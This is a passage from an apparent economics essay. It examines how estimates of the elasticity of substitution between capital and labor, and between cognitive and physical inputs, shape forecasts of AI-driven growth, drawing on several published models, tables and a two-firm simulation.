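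Because the second term can't be negative, σ between capital and labor is never lower than the task elasticity. It also need not stay constant, since it depends on how many tasks are close to switching. *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, by Lashkari, Li and colleagues, works this out for computer vision, where training a model is a fixed cost that pays off only if a firm does the task on a large scale. In the paper's economic model, as computing gets cheaper, the elasticity between labor and AI falls from above one to below one, presumably because many tasks are close to switching at first and few are later. Labor's share of income shrinks and then recovers.

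### What capital-labor estimates say about tasks

Jones and Tonetti use this result to treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks. If the capital-labor elasticity is 0.5 to 0.7, or 0.3 as Gechert and colleagues' preferred methods suggest, the task elasticity must be lower. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 and cite computers' shrinking share of income as further support.

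An upper bound allows any value down to zero, so 0.3 is a choice rather than an estimate, and that choice has since changed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog reply from July, gives the value as 0.2. The working paper that Jones and Tonetti issued in November 2026 seems to use 0.2 as well. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) quotes the working paper's result that output would fall by 68% if tasks worth 1% of GDP became ten times less productive. The CES formula gives a fall of 68% at 0.2 and 39% at 0.3. Unless another date is given, the figures below come from the March 2026 version, which uses 0.3.

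Estimates of σ include different amounts of task switching, depending on the method economists used. Raval's comparisons between high-wage and low-wage towns include task switching when the machines already exist and factories in both towns can buy them. They leave out the invention of new machines, because an invention reaches both towns at once.

Time-series regressions have the opposite difficulty, since automation in those data looks like labor-augmenting progress. Jones and Tonetti calculate that in US private business since 1950 the labor-augmenting term of the CES function grew by 2.3% a year while the capital-augmenting term shrank by 1.0% a year. The capital term can shrink without machines getting worse, because automation spreads the available capital over more tasks. It also concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises the labor term. With a task elasticity of 0.3, the 3.3-point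 gap between these growth rates would raise capital per worker by about 2.3% a year even if prices never changed. A regression with a time trend attributes most of that growth to the trend, so the estimated σ excludes most of the effect of automation. Forecasters then use that σ to predict what automation will do.

The task model can also explain stable income shares without the previous section's assumption that σ is one or that progress is purely labor-augmenting. If tasks are complements, better machines lower capital's share of income, but giving machines more tasks raises it, and either effect can be larger. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share was 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models machines that improve with data from their own use, the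 spread of automation outweighs the effect of cheaper machine work, so capital's share rises even though tasks are complements. A rising capital share is therefore weak evidence that σ is above one.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They find that a firm gains nothing at the moment it switches a task, because it switches just when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. For total factor productivity, meaning output growth beyond what larger amounts of capital and labor explain, their equation is

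productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Productivity in US private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved relative to people by at least 3.6% a year. Multiplied by capital's share of about 35%, that relative improvement accounts for all of the growth. They estimate that the baseline, which covers people getting better at given tasks and everything else except machines' relative improvement, contributed at most −0.1% a year.

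They then imagine that machines had improved just as quickly but firms could not use them for any task that people did in 1950. The economy would have today's engines and computers but would still employ elevator operators and typists. As machine work got cheaper, spending on it would have shrunk, and capital's share of income would have fallen nearly to zero. Better machines would then have added almost nothing to growth, and productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

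This result depends on two weakly measured numbers, the task elasticity and the automation rate. The lost share is 57% if the task elasticity is 0.1 and 134% if it is 0.5. A lost share of 134% would mean that productivity had fallen for 73 years while machines kept improving. The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti estimated it at 1.7% a year for private business by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. If the true rate was half that, machines may have gained on people by as little as 0.1% a year, and the baseline may have contributed as much as 1.1% a year, nearly all of the growth. Jones and Tonetti wrote in January 2026 that ChatGPT's estimate was the key weak link in their results.

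The automation rate and the task elasticity also constrain each other. The baseline can be at most 2.3% − automation rate / (1 − task elasticity). That limit can't be negative if people haven't become worse at their tasks and nothing else has dragged productivity down. With an automation rate of 1.7%, the task elasticity must therefore be below about 0.26, which may be one reason for the later move to 0.2. With half that automation rate, it could be as high as about 0.6. So the case for a very low task elasticity rests partly on the history of automation that ChatGPT produced.

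### Two simulations

In their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so funds more research.

In the first simulation, machines throughout the economy continue to improve relative to people by 3.6% a year. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, by 9.5% a year relative to people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The infinite income comes from the equations, which include no land or energy that could run short. The second simulation also begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the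 actual rate, so an economy that accelerated later would presumably reach that point later.

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with three assumptions about how many tasks people will still do in the long run. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the simulations set at 0.5% a year. In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. At the historical pace, the three cases look the same for 75 years.

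Both simulations use a task elasticity of 0.3, so the difference between 2.5% growth in 2075 and infinite income around 2060 is entirely due to speed. Whether growth settles down or explodes in the middle case depends on Φ (phi), a measure of how strongly ideas feed back into more ideas:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − task elasticity)) ÷ growth of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above one and eventually settles if Φ is below one. People improve by 0.5%, output grows by 3%, and the automation rate is 1.7% in the historical case and 4% in the computer case. The table shows how these and some other results from the same model change with the task elasticity.

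| Result | Task elasticity 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Output if machines do a third of today's work for free | 1.05 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Output if machines do 95% of today's work for free and the rest stays human | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| Φ at the historical pace of automation | 0.8 | about 1 | 1.3 |
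| Φ at the computer industry's pace | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The task elasticity matters most when some work is never automated. In the third row, output ranges from 1.4 to 20 times today's level depending on the elasticity. Whether and when growth explodes depends mostly on the speed of automation. At the computer industry's pace, growth explodes at every elasticity in the table, and by the formula it would explode even at zero. At the historical pace, it explodes only if the elasticity is above about a third, which is uncomfortably close to 0.3. But with Φ near one, the economy changes so slowly that whether growth eventually explodes hardly affects this century.

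The simulated results have changed between versions. In the baseline case, income in 2060 was 19% above trend in January's version and 13% above in March's. In Jones's May slides, growth in the computer case reaches 13% by 2040, up from about 10% in March. Bayesian Investor reports the same 13% with a task elasticity of 0.2, so growth was faster with a lower elasticity. Other inputs must also have changed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is hard to reconcile with Bayesian Investor's view that the elasticity accounts for nearly all of the slowness in Jones's forecasts.

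Bayesian Investor's main objection, that automation may become much faster than it was in the past, is stronger. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, they will have taken over half in about 40 years. At 4%, that takes about 17 years. Jones and Tonetti call these two cases extremes, but both rates come from the past. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots that match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. If AI and robots took over 90% of the remaining tasks in ten years, the automation rate would be about 23% a year, far outside the range Jones and Tonetti considered. The disagreement is therefore about how fast robotics will advance, and estimates of σ provide no evidence on that.

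### The same evidence for the opposite forecast

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) accept that capital and labor have been complements for centuries, but expect full automation to change this. As long as workers are necessary, accumulating capital lowers its return, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. It also raises wages and limits the incomes of the rich, which is why they think Piketty was wrong about past inequality. Once robots and computers can do all the work, they expect each new robot to be as useful as the last and capital's share of income to rise toward 100%.

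They also argue from history that labor was a bottleneck. If machines could already have multiplied without workers, capital accumulation alone could have sustained growth, and each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently. Instead, growth in the richest economies has been roughly steady.

Trammell and Patel expect a larger change because σ was low in the past, which leaves more complementarity to lose. Jones and Tonetti use the same low σ to predict a slow acceleration. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, since Trammell and Patel's world is the full-automation case in Jones and Tonetti's model. Trammell and Patel give no date for full automation. Their main argument that it will come is that it would be enormously valuable, which is a good reason to expect people to try.

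Complementarity can also persist until very late in automation. Jones's slides cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay for the remaining tasks, whereas automating every task, as self-driving cars may do to Uber drivers, lowers pay. Pay data from a partly automated job would not help predict the effect of automating it fully.

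### How far capital's share could rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that Trammell and Patel skip a step. Even if AI raised σ above one, capital's share would rise but not necessarily approach 100%. It would approach 100% only if capital kept accumulating forever, and people invest only while the return covers depreciation plus the return they require for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5% a year.

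In the CES formula, whether capital accumulates without limit depends on how far σ rises. Suppose capital earns 40% of income, the capital stock is worth three years of output, equipment loses 5% of its value each year, and savers require another 4%. Capital now earns about 13% a year, and it keeps accumulating unless that return falls to 9%. At that point, capital's share of income has risen to only 49% if σ becomes 1.5, or to 72% if σ becomes 2.5. If σ is above about 3.3, the return never falls to 9% and capital accumulates without limit.

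Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. If equipment lost 8% of its value a year instead of 5%, σ would have to be nearly 10. But this calculation assumes that machines' productivity stays constant. If machines kept getting more productive, the return would keep recovering, and capital's share would eventually approach 100% for any σ above one, unless obsolescence also sped up. The objection therefore seems to be stronger evidence that the transition could be long than that it would stop.

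Albrecht also goes too far in writing that labor would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. If a robot that does a cleaner's work costs $10 an hour, firms will still pay a cleaner $10 an hour. The wage falls only as far as the robot's cost does, and labor's share of income goes to zero because the number of robots keeps growing.

### Work that growth can do without

Pascual Restrepo reached a similar conclusion about wages in a 2025 paper on an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live theater is probably supplementary. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows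 in step with computing power, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labor's share of income falls to zero.

A CES function with a task elasticity below one treats every task as essential, so it leaves no room for supplementary work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports. If people must always do such tasks, their formula implies that a shortage of athletes would eventually limit steel output, which is hard to believe. But people who can buy all the steel they want may spend most of their extra income on teachers and athletes, and growth measured in what people value could still slow down. An elasticity estimated for all tasks together averages over essential and supplementary work, so it can't tell us whether the work that stays human would limit growth.

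### Research aimed at whatever is scarce

Inventors also respond to scarcity. When one input is scarce and expensive, a method that saves it is worth more, so research moves toward saving it, which economists call directed technical change. Trammell and Patel give the example of an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do equivalent work. Making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Most actual innovations save labor instead, so they infer that labor has been the bottleneck. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Inventors may save labor simply because machines are easier to improve than people.

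Directed research raises σ over the long run. As capital accumulates, inventors find ways to make scarce workers more productive, which makes the extra capital more useful. In the simplest version of Daron Acemoglu's model, a σ of 0.5 with fixed technology becomes 1 ÷ (2 − 0.5), or about 0.67, once research has responded. The same formula moves any σ below one closer to one, but never past it. Research that makes workers more productive can therefore weaken a bottleneck, but removing it requires machines that do the work instead.

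If AI made thinking cheap, directed research would shift to tasks that were still expensive, such as packing, wiring and nursing. Jones and Tonetti's simulations leave this out, because a single stock of ideas improves machines at the same rate for every task. If many AI researchers concentrated on the tasks that are hardest to automate, the last stage of automation could go much faster than in either simulation.

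But a solution can be valuable and still take a long time to find. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, whose value has been obvious for decades. In 2005, cars drove themselves through a desert race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

### The tasks that remain

Everyone in this dispute accepts that capital and labor have been complements, and that this is little evidence of whether they will stay so. A σ estimated from past data describes an economy in which firms could not buy machines to do some tasks. It reflects how hard it was to do without those tasks, and how readily firms automated the ones that machines could do. The data can't show whether machines can do the remaining tasks until firms start using them for those tasks.

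Suppose two warehouses pay the same wages and have automated the same 81 of their 100 tasks, at the same pace and with the same machines. In the first, a robot that could do the other 19 tasks exists but costs twice as much as the workers. In the second, no such robot exists. An economist would estimate the same σ for both. If the price of robots then fell by more than half, the first warehouse would stop employing people, while the second would still need them for the 19 tasks.

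## Capital and labor are not the same pair as cognitive and physical inputs

Estimates of σ between capital and labor group a warehouse robot with an accounting program as capital, and a cleaner with an accountant as labor. To forecast how far abundant cognitive work can raise output, we need to group the program with the accountant as cognitive inputs, and the robot with the cleaner as physical inputs.

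The next table sorts inputs both ways and gives each group's rough share of US income.

| | People | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Accountants, designers, dispatchers: 26–40% | Software and computers: 4% |
| Physical | Cleaners, electricians, warehouse workers: 17–31% | Robots, trucks, buildings: 39% |

The capital figures come from *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (Eden and Gaggl, 2017), which puts labor's share of US income in 2013 at 57%. Its figure for physical capital includes housing. The ranges for people reflect two ways of separating cognitive from physical work. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that jobs people can do entirely from home earn about 46% of US wages. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) found that manual occupations earn 30%. The remaining 70% includes surgeons and teachers, whose work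 is cognitive but has to be done in person.

Some inputs don't fit neatly into the table. A computer does cognitive work in an accounting firm, but in an AI laboratory it is better treated as a physical input, because researchers need it to run experiments.

Economists have mostly measured σ between capital and labor, but a forecast about AI needs σ between cognitive and physical inputs. The two would be similar if capital were mostly physical and labor mostly cognitive, or the reverse. Capital is mostly physical, with physical capital earning 98% of all capital income in 1950 and still 90% in 2013, but labor includes both cognitive and physical work.

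The formula for combining plants also works for combining the rows of the table, and it makes σ between capital and labor a weighted average of three other elasticities. With the shares in the table, 49 to 70% of the weight is on how easily machines replace manual workers, about 15% is on how easily software replaces office workers, and only the remaining 15 to 36% is on how easily cognitive and physical work replace each other.

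So we could learn little about σ between cognitive and physical inputs even from a perfect estimate of σ between capital and labor. Suppose the true capital-labor figure is 0.6 and the narrower definition of cognitive work is right. If σ between capital and labor averages 0.5 within the rows, σ between the rows must be 1.15. If it averages 0.7, σ between the rows must be 0.05. Under the broader definition, the two values are 0.78 and 0.42. A forecaster would therefore have to know substitution within the rows very precisely to learn anything useful from the capital-labor literature, and nobody does.

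### Borrowing from manufacturing

Kording, an AI researcher, and Marinescu, an economist, model an economy with a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Each sector uses both labor and capital, and a CES function combines their outputs. The intelligence sector covers work that people or machines can do remotely, so surgery, classroom teaching and courtroom advocacy count as physical. AI gradually takes over the intelligence tasks, and the workers it displaces move to the physical sector.

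They acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between the intelligence and physical sectors. They set it at 0.6, the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for capital and labor in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital roughly corresponds to the physical sector and labor to the intelligence sector. They also use 0.6 for capital and labor inside the physical sector, which is closer to what Oberfield and Raval measured with factory data.

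These choices are not very consistent with each other. Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity between AI and people in the intelligence sector at 2.2, a figure from studies of how buyers switch between similar traded goods. Averaged with the weights above, their three elasticities imply an economy-wide capital-labor σ of about 0.83, well above the 0.6 they started from. Herrendorf and colleagues estimated an economy-wide σ of 0.84, but the match is probably a coincidence.

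Because a σ of 0.6 is below one, the gains from adding more AI eventually level off, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. By their equations, output still tends toward about 18 times what it would be with no automation. That limit would be about 8 times if σ were 0.5 and millions of times if σ were 0.9, the highest value below one that they test.

The ceiling is so high mainly because they give the physical sector a small weight in output, equal to about a quarter of income before automation. They say they chose that weight to illustrate a path on which wages rise and then fall. In the table of income shares, the physical row earns 56 to 70%. The weight matters as much here as the borrowed elasticity. With σ still at 0.6 and no workers changing sectors, the ceiling is 8 times today's output if the physical share is a quarter, and 1.7 to 2.4 times if it is 56 to 70%.

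The elasticity has a large effect on wages. If AI takes over more and more tasks while AI capital stays fixed, wages in the baseline rise and then fall. If AI capital also doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. With an elasticity of 1.33 and AI capital doubling every two years, wages fall until AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks, then grow without limit. When physical work is hard to replace, the economy as a whole does worse, but displaced workers do better because they move into the work that has become scarce.

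Kording and Marinescu support the assumption of complementarity with evidence that people with very high IQs don't earn proportionately more, that research productivity has been falling, and that chatbots had saved workers little time. Americans who used generative AI in 2024 reported saving 5.4% of their time, which came to 1.4% across all workers. But savings that small raise output by about the same amount whether σ is 0.5 or 2, so we can't infer σ from them. The evidence on IQ doesn't help much either, because it compares individuals' earnings, and a firm may gain a lot from a brilliant manager even if the manager's salary doesn't reflect it.

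Other forecasters assume an elasticity instead of borrowing an estimate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, notes that walking and grasping, which people find easy, are much harder for computers than mathematics. Bara concludes that if computers can never do some essential physical tasks, labor keeps a constant positive share of income however much computing power grows. This result depends on setting the elasticity between cognitive and physical work (σ) at exactly one. In the same model, labor's share would rise toward 100% if σ were below one and fall toward zero if σ were above one.

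### Borrowing from the pandemic

The Epoch AI forecast, written by Matthew Barnett, does not use the capital-labor literature. It splits work into tasks that people can do remotely and tasks they can't, which is close to the distinction between the rows. Barnett had GPT-4o, a language model, sort the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and it classed 34% of them as remote. The five most important tasks were all remote in just 13% of occupations, so most jobs combine cognitive and physical work.

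Barnett used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment to estimate σ between remote and other work. About a third of US workers began working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett fitted a CES function to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, but warned readers not to take the exact number seriously. A rough calculation shows why the pandemic seemed to favor a high σ. Suppose remote workers went from a tenth of the workforce to four tenths, and everyone had earned the same before the shift. If σ were 0.5, output would fall by 27%, because the remaining in-person workers would be a severe bottleneck. If σ were 12.9, output would fall by about 2%.

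The warning is justified, because several things push the estimate up. When an accountant moves from an office to a kitchen table, the regression counts the move as remote work replacing in-person work, even though no cognitive work has replaced any physical work. The people who went home were also those whose jobs suited it best. Nurses, meatpackers and truck drivers mostly kept going to work, so the data provide almost no evidence about what would happen if their work had to be done from a laptop. Historically large government payments also supported spending, and GDP statistics may have missed losses in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

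Barnett considers another explanation, that much office work could always have been done remotely and people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. He argues that this wouldn't change the conclusion, since a larger share of remote work also means more work for AI to take over, but it would change the conclusion a great deal. If 60% of work were remote and σ were 0.5, output could reach at most 2.5 times today's level, before counting any workers who change jobs, which is a big gain but not a tenfold one.

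Epoch AI also uses σ between skilled and unskilled labor, which Havranek and colleagues put at about 4 after correcting for bias. This pair is nearer to cognitive and physical inputs than capital and labor are, because college graduates do more of the thinking. But some skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to be present, and some workers without degrees, such as many in call centers, can work from anywhere. Those studies also measure how easily employers replace one kind of worker with another. Graduates can replace waiters because graduates can carry plates too, which doesn't show that cognitive work can replace physical work.

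The forecast's low σ of 0.5 comes from the food comparison in the opening section, but it isn't really a lower bound. Economists who set this value for developing countries have used values from 0.34 to 0.6, and studies of how industries substitute between the materials they buy from each other often find values close to zero.

Epoch AI's main conclusion doesn't need a σ as high as 12.9. With a σ of 10, the CES formula turns a thousandfold rise in remote work into about 300 times today's output, and even a σ of 4 gives 240 times. Barnett himself considers only a tenfold expansion probable, though he doesn't exclude a hundredfold one. With 34% of work remote, tenfold growth requires a σ of only about 1 if remote work rises a thousandfold, or about 1.4 if it rises a hundredfold. The disagreement with Kording and Marinescu is over whether σ between the rows is nearer 0.6 or 1.2, and evidence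 from the pandemic can't settle that. It is also unclear whether any single value would hold over a thousandfold rise, a problem the next section illustrates with a simulation of two kinds of firm.

### What happened when computing got cheap

Computers have already made some cognitive work far cheaper, so their history seems a natural source of evidence on σ between cognitive and physical inputs. Jones and Tonetti take the fall in computers' share of US business income since its peak around 2000 as a sign that σ is below one.

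Eden and Gaggl seem to have found the opposite. In their data, information and communication technology (ICT) earned 0.63% of US income in 1950, 1.2% in 1967 and 4.1% in 2013, while its price fell by about 85% relative to other goods. An input that gets cheaper and earns a growing share looks like a gross substitute. Using a CES function, Eden and Gaggl estimated an elasticity of about 1.4 between ICT capital and non-routine workers, such as managers and professionals.

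Part of the conflict comes from the dates covered, since both series rose until about 2000. Another part probably comes from definitions, since Eden and Gaggl include software, telephones, fax machines and home computers. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, found that the share of US income going to software capital has risen sharply since 2017. Hardware's share may well have fallen over the same period. Most of the recent rise in software's share was in the industries that produce software, and the share grew only modestly elsewhere. Accounting may explain some of that difference, because when a bank rents software through the cloud, statisticians record the payment as a running cost for the bank and as capital income for the provider.

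Neither series gives a reliable estimate of σ. Eden and Gaggl's 1.4 comes from 47 years of data, but they replaced the yearly figures with fitted trends to remove short swings, and their result hardly changes if they use only the first and last years. They are in effect comparing one long rise in ICT's relative income with one long rise in its relative quantity, and new uses for computers could have caused the rise in income just as easily as a high σ. The same objection applies to the fall that Jones and Tonetti report since 2000, because businesses may have run out of good new uses for a while.

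In Eden and Gaggl's simulation, cheaper ICT leads firms to hold 16 times as much of it, but output rises by only 14%, even with an elasticity above one. ICT started with less than 2% of income, and an input that small can multiply many times before it raises total output much.

### Software in French firms

Data on individual firms give a better estimate because economists can compare firms that faced different prices in the same years. *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2019) uses data on French firms' spending on hardware and software from 1995 to 2007. Between 1990 and 2015, the cost of using IT equipment in France fell by more than half relative to that of other capital.

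Larger firms used more IT per worker than smaller firms in the same industry, probably because coordinating many people and sites takes more information. When IT gets cheaper, firms that rely on it grow, and as they grow they need still more of it. Ignoring this effect would make substitution look easier than it is, so Lashkari and colleagues included firm size in the production function. To isolate price differences that the firms had not caused themselves, they predicted the price of software relative to wages from economy-wide changes and each firm's exposure to those changes. They estimated σ between IT and all other inputs at 0.39, and at 0.48 in manufacturing alone.

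Their model also explains how cheap IT can leave labor's share of income unchanged in the whole economy. IT and other inputs are complements, so falling IT prices raised labor's share in the typical firm by about 2 percentage points. But large firms gained the most from cheap IT and won customers from smaller ones. Large firms pay out less of their income in wages, so this shift lowered labor's economy-wide share by about the same amount. In the published version, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) keep the distinction between substitution and scale and conclude that falling IT prices explain much of the growing dominance of large firms.

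Bontadini and colleagues found nearly the same number in very different data. Using nine industries in twelve countries from 1998 to 2019, they estimated σ at 0.39 between software and all other inputs, 0.82 for ICT as a whole, including hardware, and 0.54 between capital and labor. They expect the estimates to be somewhat too low because cloud payments hide part of the software that firms use. Their data are also a limited guide to AI because the price of ICT fell by just 0.6% a year between 2011 and 2019 in their figures, though this may understate the true decline.

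These studies measure something different from Kording and Marinescu's 0.6, so they are weaker support for it than they first appear. Software is one cell of the two-by-two table, and "all other inputs" means the other three. If software substitutes first for the office workers in the cell beside it, then 90 to 95% of the measured σ reflects how well software replaces them, and only 5 to 10% reflects how well cognitive work replaces physical work. A σ of 0.39 therefore mainly means that the software of 1995 to 2007 was a poor replacement for accountants and managers. That is believable, since the software could only follow rules that someone had written down, but AI is most likely to change this part of the estimate.

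### Energy and the oil shocks

Energy is a physical input that nearly all production needs, and its price has jumped several times. In a 2021 paper on how economies adapt to scarce resources, John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson fitted a production function to US data, with fossil energy as one input and a bundle of capital and labor as the other. They estimated that σ between the two was close to zero from one year to the next. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, people still had the same cars, furnaces and factories, so most of the adjustment came later.

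But the high prices also made energy-saving inventions more valuable, and energy-saving technology began improving rapidly when the oil shocks hit. Hassler and colleagues conclude that substitution is much easier in the long run than in the short run, even if none is possible with a given set of machines. This is the clearest historical case of directed technical change weakening a physical bottleneck. In a way, thinking also replaced a physical input, since engineers found ways to get the same heat and mileage from less fuel.

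The comparison with AI has limits. Energy takes only a small percentage of income, while physical inputs together take more than half. Engineers could save oil by using other physical inputs, such as insulation and better engines, but only thought is available for saving on physical inputs as a whole. The oil savings also reached the economy only as people replaced their cars and furnaces, which took decades. AI might find the designs much sooner, but people would still have to build the new cars and furnaces.

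### Hardware and software

The economist Jakub Growiec has built a model of production that separates physical from cognitive inputs, which Growiec calls hardware and software in a broad sense. Hardware is whatever performs physical action, including muscles, trucks and computer chips. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, including an engineer's judgment, a computer program or an AI. People and machines can replace each other within each group, but hardware and software are gross complements, because neither action nor instructions can produce anything useful alone.

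This is the pair that forecasters of AI need, and counting chips as hardware is a real improvement, because an AI limited mainly by computing power is short of hardware even though it does only cognitive work. But the argument for complementarity, that a recipe can't cook itself, shows only that production needs some of both inputs. That is also true when σ is exactly one. In that Cobb-Douglas case, output is zero without hardware, but it can still grow without limit as software increases. Output has a ceiling only if σ is below one, which the argument doesn't establish.

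Measuring the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical inputs would mean tracking the income and quantity of each over time. Eden and Gaggl's figures for workers show how hard this is. Non-routine occupations are a rough stand-in for cognitive work, although they include waiters and exclude office clerks. Between 1967 and 2013, their share of US income rose from 26% to 36%, and both their numbers and their pay rose relative to those of routine workers. In a CES function for two inputs with unchanging technology, an input that becomes more plentiful relative to the other must also become cheaper relative to it. Eden and Gaggl's regression gave a result that the CES function doesn't allow, except when they assumed that the two groups are one kind of labor with different amounts of skill. Technology evidently favored non-routine workers over this period, and without knowing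 by how much, we can't work out σ.

### Which history comes nearest

Computing looks like the nearest analogue to AI. It supplies cognitive work, its price collapsed, and firms have had decades to respond. But its elasticity shouldn't be applied to AI, because it mostly describes how badly older software replaced office workers. The pattern over time seems more likely to carry over. Computing's share of income rose for decades while businesses found new uses for it, and hardware's share then fell as the price kept dropping. If AI follows the same path, its early years will look like a σ above one, and forecasts fitted to those years will be too optimistic.

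The evidence on energy is the better guide to σ between the rows, although it covers only one physical input. It suggests strong complementarity within a few years and much less over several decades. The low elasticity between broad goods and services also suggests strong complementarity in the short run. I would guess that σ is between 0.4 and 0.8 for the first decade or so, but I wouldn't rule out a value slightly above one over a longer period.

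The table gives the output ceiling for different values of σ and for different parts of the economy that AI might make abundant, with all other inputs held fixed.

| What becomes abundant | Share of income today | Ceiling if σ is 0.4 | Ceiling if σ is 0.6 | Ceiling if σ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and computers only | 4% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| All cognitive work, narrow definition | 30% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
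| All cognitive work, broad definition | 44% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 10 |

In the table, the row (how much AI can do) matters about as much as the column (σ). If AI is only better software, even a σ of 0.8 leaves the economy less than a fifth richer. If AI can do everything accountants, designers and managers do, the same σ allows output to grow four- to tenfold. Forecasters can't learn which row applies from the history of computing, because no earlier software could take over most of the cognitive work that people do.

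## Extrapolating far beyond the observed range

Estimates of σ come from modest price changes near the input mix that firms already use, and firms may respond much more or much less at a very different mix. In the CES function, σ is the same at every mix, an assumption economists accept largely because it makes the function easy to work with. Growiec and Mućk (2015) developed more flexible functions, in which σ rises or falls steadily with factor shares or capital per worker, and fitted them to post-war US data. Forecasters who use these functions still have to assume that the fitted relationship holds far outside the data.

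In a Forethought paper on bottlenecks in AI research, Tom Davidson says that the ratio of labor to capital behind a typical estimate varies by only about a factor of two. Forecasts about AI often multiply cognitive input by a thousand, which is about ten doublings. Davidson calls this extrapolation "truly heroic". Comparisons between rich and poor countries cover a wider range, but those countries also differ in technology. Data on computing cover a far wider range, but computers have never earned much more than 4% of US business income, so we can learn little from their history about an economy in which most cognitive work is nearly free.

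### When easy substitution runs out

A critic of Barnett's forecast built a small simulation in which a correct estimate of σ produces a very wrong forecast. In Barnett's optimistic case, σ between remote and on-site work stays at 10. The simulated economy also starts with a σ of about 10, and it has two firms. An accounting firm spends 75% of its budget on remote work and 25% on on-site work, and a bricklaying firm does the reverse. The accounting firm makes 34% of total sales. Each firm uses the two kinds of work in almost fixed proportions, with a σ of 0.01, but customers switch between the two firms' products very easily, with an elasticity of 44.

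The formula for combining plants gives the economy's σ. The firms differ enough in their use of remote work to make the heterogeneity index χ about 0.23, so

σ = 0.77 × 0.01 + 0.23 × 44 ≈ 10.1

Nearly all of this substitution comes from customers switching products. When remote work becomes more plentiful, accounting gets cheaper relative to bricklaying, customers buy more accounting, and on-site workers move from bricklaying to accounting. This continues until bricklaying has almost disappeared. Customers then have almost nothing left to switch away from, so χ falls to about zero and the economy's σ drops to 0.01, the same as the accounting firm's.

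The table compares this economy with one where σ stays at 10. In both, remote work starts with 42% of income, the share that the two firms' budgets imply.

| Remote work multiplied by | Output if σ stays at 10 | Output with two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 39 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 2.3 |

Until remote work has quadrupled, the two economies produce almost exactly the same output. Most real estimates cover a range no wider than a doubling. An economist with perfect data over that range would correctly estimate σ at about 10, but using that value to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase would overestimate it by a factor of more than 150.

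The example is extreme, since customers don't see accounting and bricklaying as near-perfect substitutes. The size of the error also depends on details that aggregate data don't show. In another version, customers' elasticity is 10 and the firms are much more specialized, so that remote work takes 99% of accounting's budget and 1% of bricklaying's. The economy's σ again starts near 10 and falls below one, but output rises more than fiftyfold before it levels off, because accounting can expand a long way with very few on-site workers.

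The mechanism can operate without such extreme numbers. σ for a whole economy is an average over many kinds of substitution, and the weights change as the economy does. If people want physical and cognitive goods in fairly fixed proportions, the goods that AI can't make cheaper will take a growing share of spending. The economy's σ will then depend more and more on how hard it is to make those goods with fewer physical inputs.

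### Methods that nobody uses yet

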